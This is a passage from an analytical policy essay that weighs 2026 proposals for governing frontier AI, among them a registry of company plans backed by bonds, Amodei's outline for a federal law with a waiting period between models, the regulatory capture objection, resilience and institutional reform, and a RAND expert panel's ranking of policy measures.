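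A registry would help with the coordination limit within one country, or between allies that shared their plans. Mengesha thinks it could start at that scale, without a global agreement, but it would not remove the competition between the United States and China.

The most serious objection is that companies will file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out. Mengesha accepts this risk and cites Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiment to support sharing plans. But the players in that experiment had also announced pledges, so announcing a plan is probably not enough.

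Mengesha suggests that companies could post a bond and lose it if they ignored their own triggers. The bond would have to be very large. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion, half the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, would lose about $4 billion in sales by withdrawing its models for a month. If it had an even chance of ignoring the trigger without losing the bond, the bond would have to exceed $8 billion for withdrawal to be the less expensive choice.

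Mengesha also replies that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later. That is reasonable for the basic version, which needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular drills. The drills may be more useful than the filings, because they show whether an organisation can do what it has promised.

### Amodei's outline for a federal law

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and wider control of the pace of development. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The government might also be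 able to block a model's training or release, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of an Axios report.

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then build still better ones. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next.

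METR's recent figures give a rough idea of the largest effect this could have. Suppose each new model doubles the length of task that AI can complete and takes 3.6 months to build, and nobody can start on the next one until the wait is over.

| Wait after each model | Time between models | Longest task after two years, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | About 2,700 hours |
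| 14 days | 4.1 months | About 1,600 hours |
| 60 days | 5.6 months | About 530 hours |
| 90 days | 6.6 months | About 340 hours |

The real effect would be smaller, because staff would keep working during the wait and could use older models. But even a partial slowdown would give testers more time to examine each model before the next one arrived. This would address the timing limit and some of the capacity limit, if the government has testers who can use the extra weeks.

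Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It has a good reason to do less alone than it wants the law to require, since a company or country that waits while its competitors continue falls behind. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and a long wait in one country raises a milder form of this concern. In September he recommended that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

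A power to block training also needs a standard for when to use it. An evaluator may be able to show that a model can break into a bank, but someone with political authority has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable. Without such a standard, the law could give a firmer legal basis to the kind of unexplained decision that Anthropic faced in June.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit. He had said in September that developers should make sure their technology was safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, that the largest companies may want rules that keep out new competitors.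 Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

Sacks's charge is more convincing for some parts of the plan than others. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue if it earned $50 billion, but half if it earned $100 million. A waiting period would probably hurt the leading company more than its followers, because it has the best model and so would gain the most from using it straight away.

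Congress could exempt small companies from the audits. However, a cheaply trained model can be very capable, as DeepSeek's V3 was, so an exemption based on cost could leave a dangerous model unaudited. Some rules that protect the public will therefore also protect large companies from competition.

Amodei acknowledged in September that his support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture. The best reply is that a company's motives do not determine whether its proposal would work. The November outline also partly answers Karpf, because the government would hold the power to block a model. But Anthropic knows far more about testing its models than legislators do, so it could still influence the technical standards. Congress could reduce that influence by paying independent experts to draft the standards.

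*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. A day later, AIAIAI.FYI reported that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also called for limits. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not expect much harm to the company, though other factors may have moved the price.

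### Resilience and institutional reform

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want many kinds of defence rather than relying mainly on slowing the technology, and they call resilience the most neglected. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast AI changes society.

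Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform institutions, not just protect them from AI. For instance, AI may speed up the discovery of medicines, but clinical trials still take years. They would ask how regulators could test medicines faster, and they criticise both people who ignore the trials and people who assume the trials must take as long as they do now.

Kapoor and colleagues differ from Amodei partly over the facts. Amodei wants a speed limit because he thinks AI could soon improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but when they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. Their result is evidence against full automation of research so far, but AI could still speed up human researchers a great deal, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggested.

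Jackson's RAND essay *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) gives another reason to favour resilience. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another. A country that recovers well from AI accidents might therefore do better than one that adopted AI first. Suppose country A gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, while country B starts three years later, gains the same amount and loses 20. B catches up at the end of year 12, when each has a total of 720.

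The coordination limit is a smaller obstacle to protecting hospitals and power grids, because a country that protects its own keeps most of the benefit, as London does with its flood walls. It therefore has a reason to act even if no other country does.

However, resilience also depends on organisations that change slowly. A criminal can use a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital may need years to replace its computer systems. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about how slowly organisations change, defenders could fall further behind with each new model. The researchers might reply that this is why institutions need reform, and they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. The two approaches are compatible, since a waiting period would be more useful if hospitals used it to repair their systems.

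### What a panel of experts preferred

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 US-based experts on AI technology and policy which of 11 categories of measures looked most promising for reducing the chance of a catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the group responded. The panel completed three online rounds in January and February 2025.

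| Most promising | Least promising |
|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Mandatory audits |
| Voluntary safety standards | Mandatory safety standards |
| | Government restrictions on who may develop or use AI |

The experts were unenthusiastic about most of the 11 categories, and as the study went on they became more doubtful that governments could carry them out. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the next five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on measures that don't need the federal government, and on narrower steps such as legal protection for researchers who look for faults in AI systems.

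The ranking supports Winter and Bullock's emphasis on information and counts against Amodei's audits, but it is weak evidence about which measures would work. An expert could rate mandatory audits poorly because the audits would fail to find dangers or because Congress would never require them. In the second case, a change in politics could make audits promising again. Policymakers can also make the experts' prediction come true by dropping every measure that experts call unrealistic.

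The panel was also small. Even if the researchers had drawn it at random from all American experts, 60 per cent support among 24 people would be compatible with anything from about 40 to 80 per cent among the whole group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from around the world in late 2025. But they rated the dangers of AI and who should deal with them, so their answers can't replace the RAND panel's ranking of laws and policies.

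The RAND experts also gave their answers before California passed its 2025 law. Their doubts about comprehensive federal action have proved correct so far, but the government showed with its export controls on Anthropic that it could impose a severe restriction without a new law.

Another RAND study, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, examines how businesses and civil society can fill some gaps in government action, for example by using market pressure to reward safety. An insurer might charge a hospital more for using an AI system that nobody had independently tested. Winter and Bullock also welcome private standards, but point out that a group of companies has no legal power over one that refuses to join.
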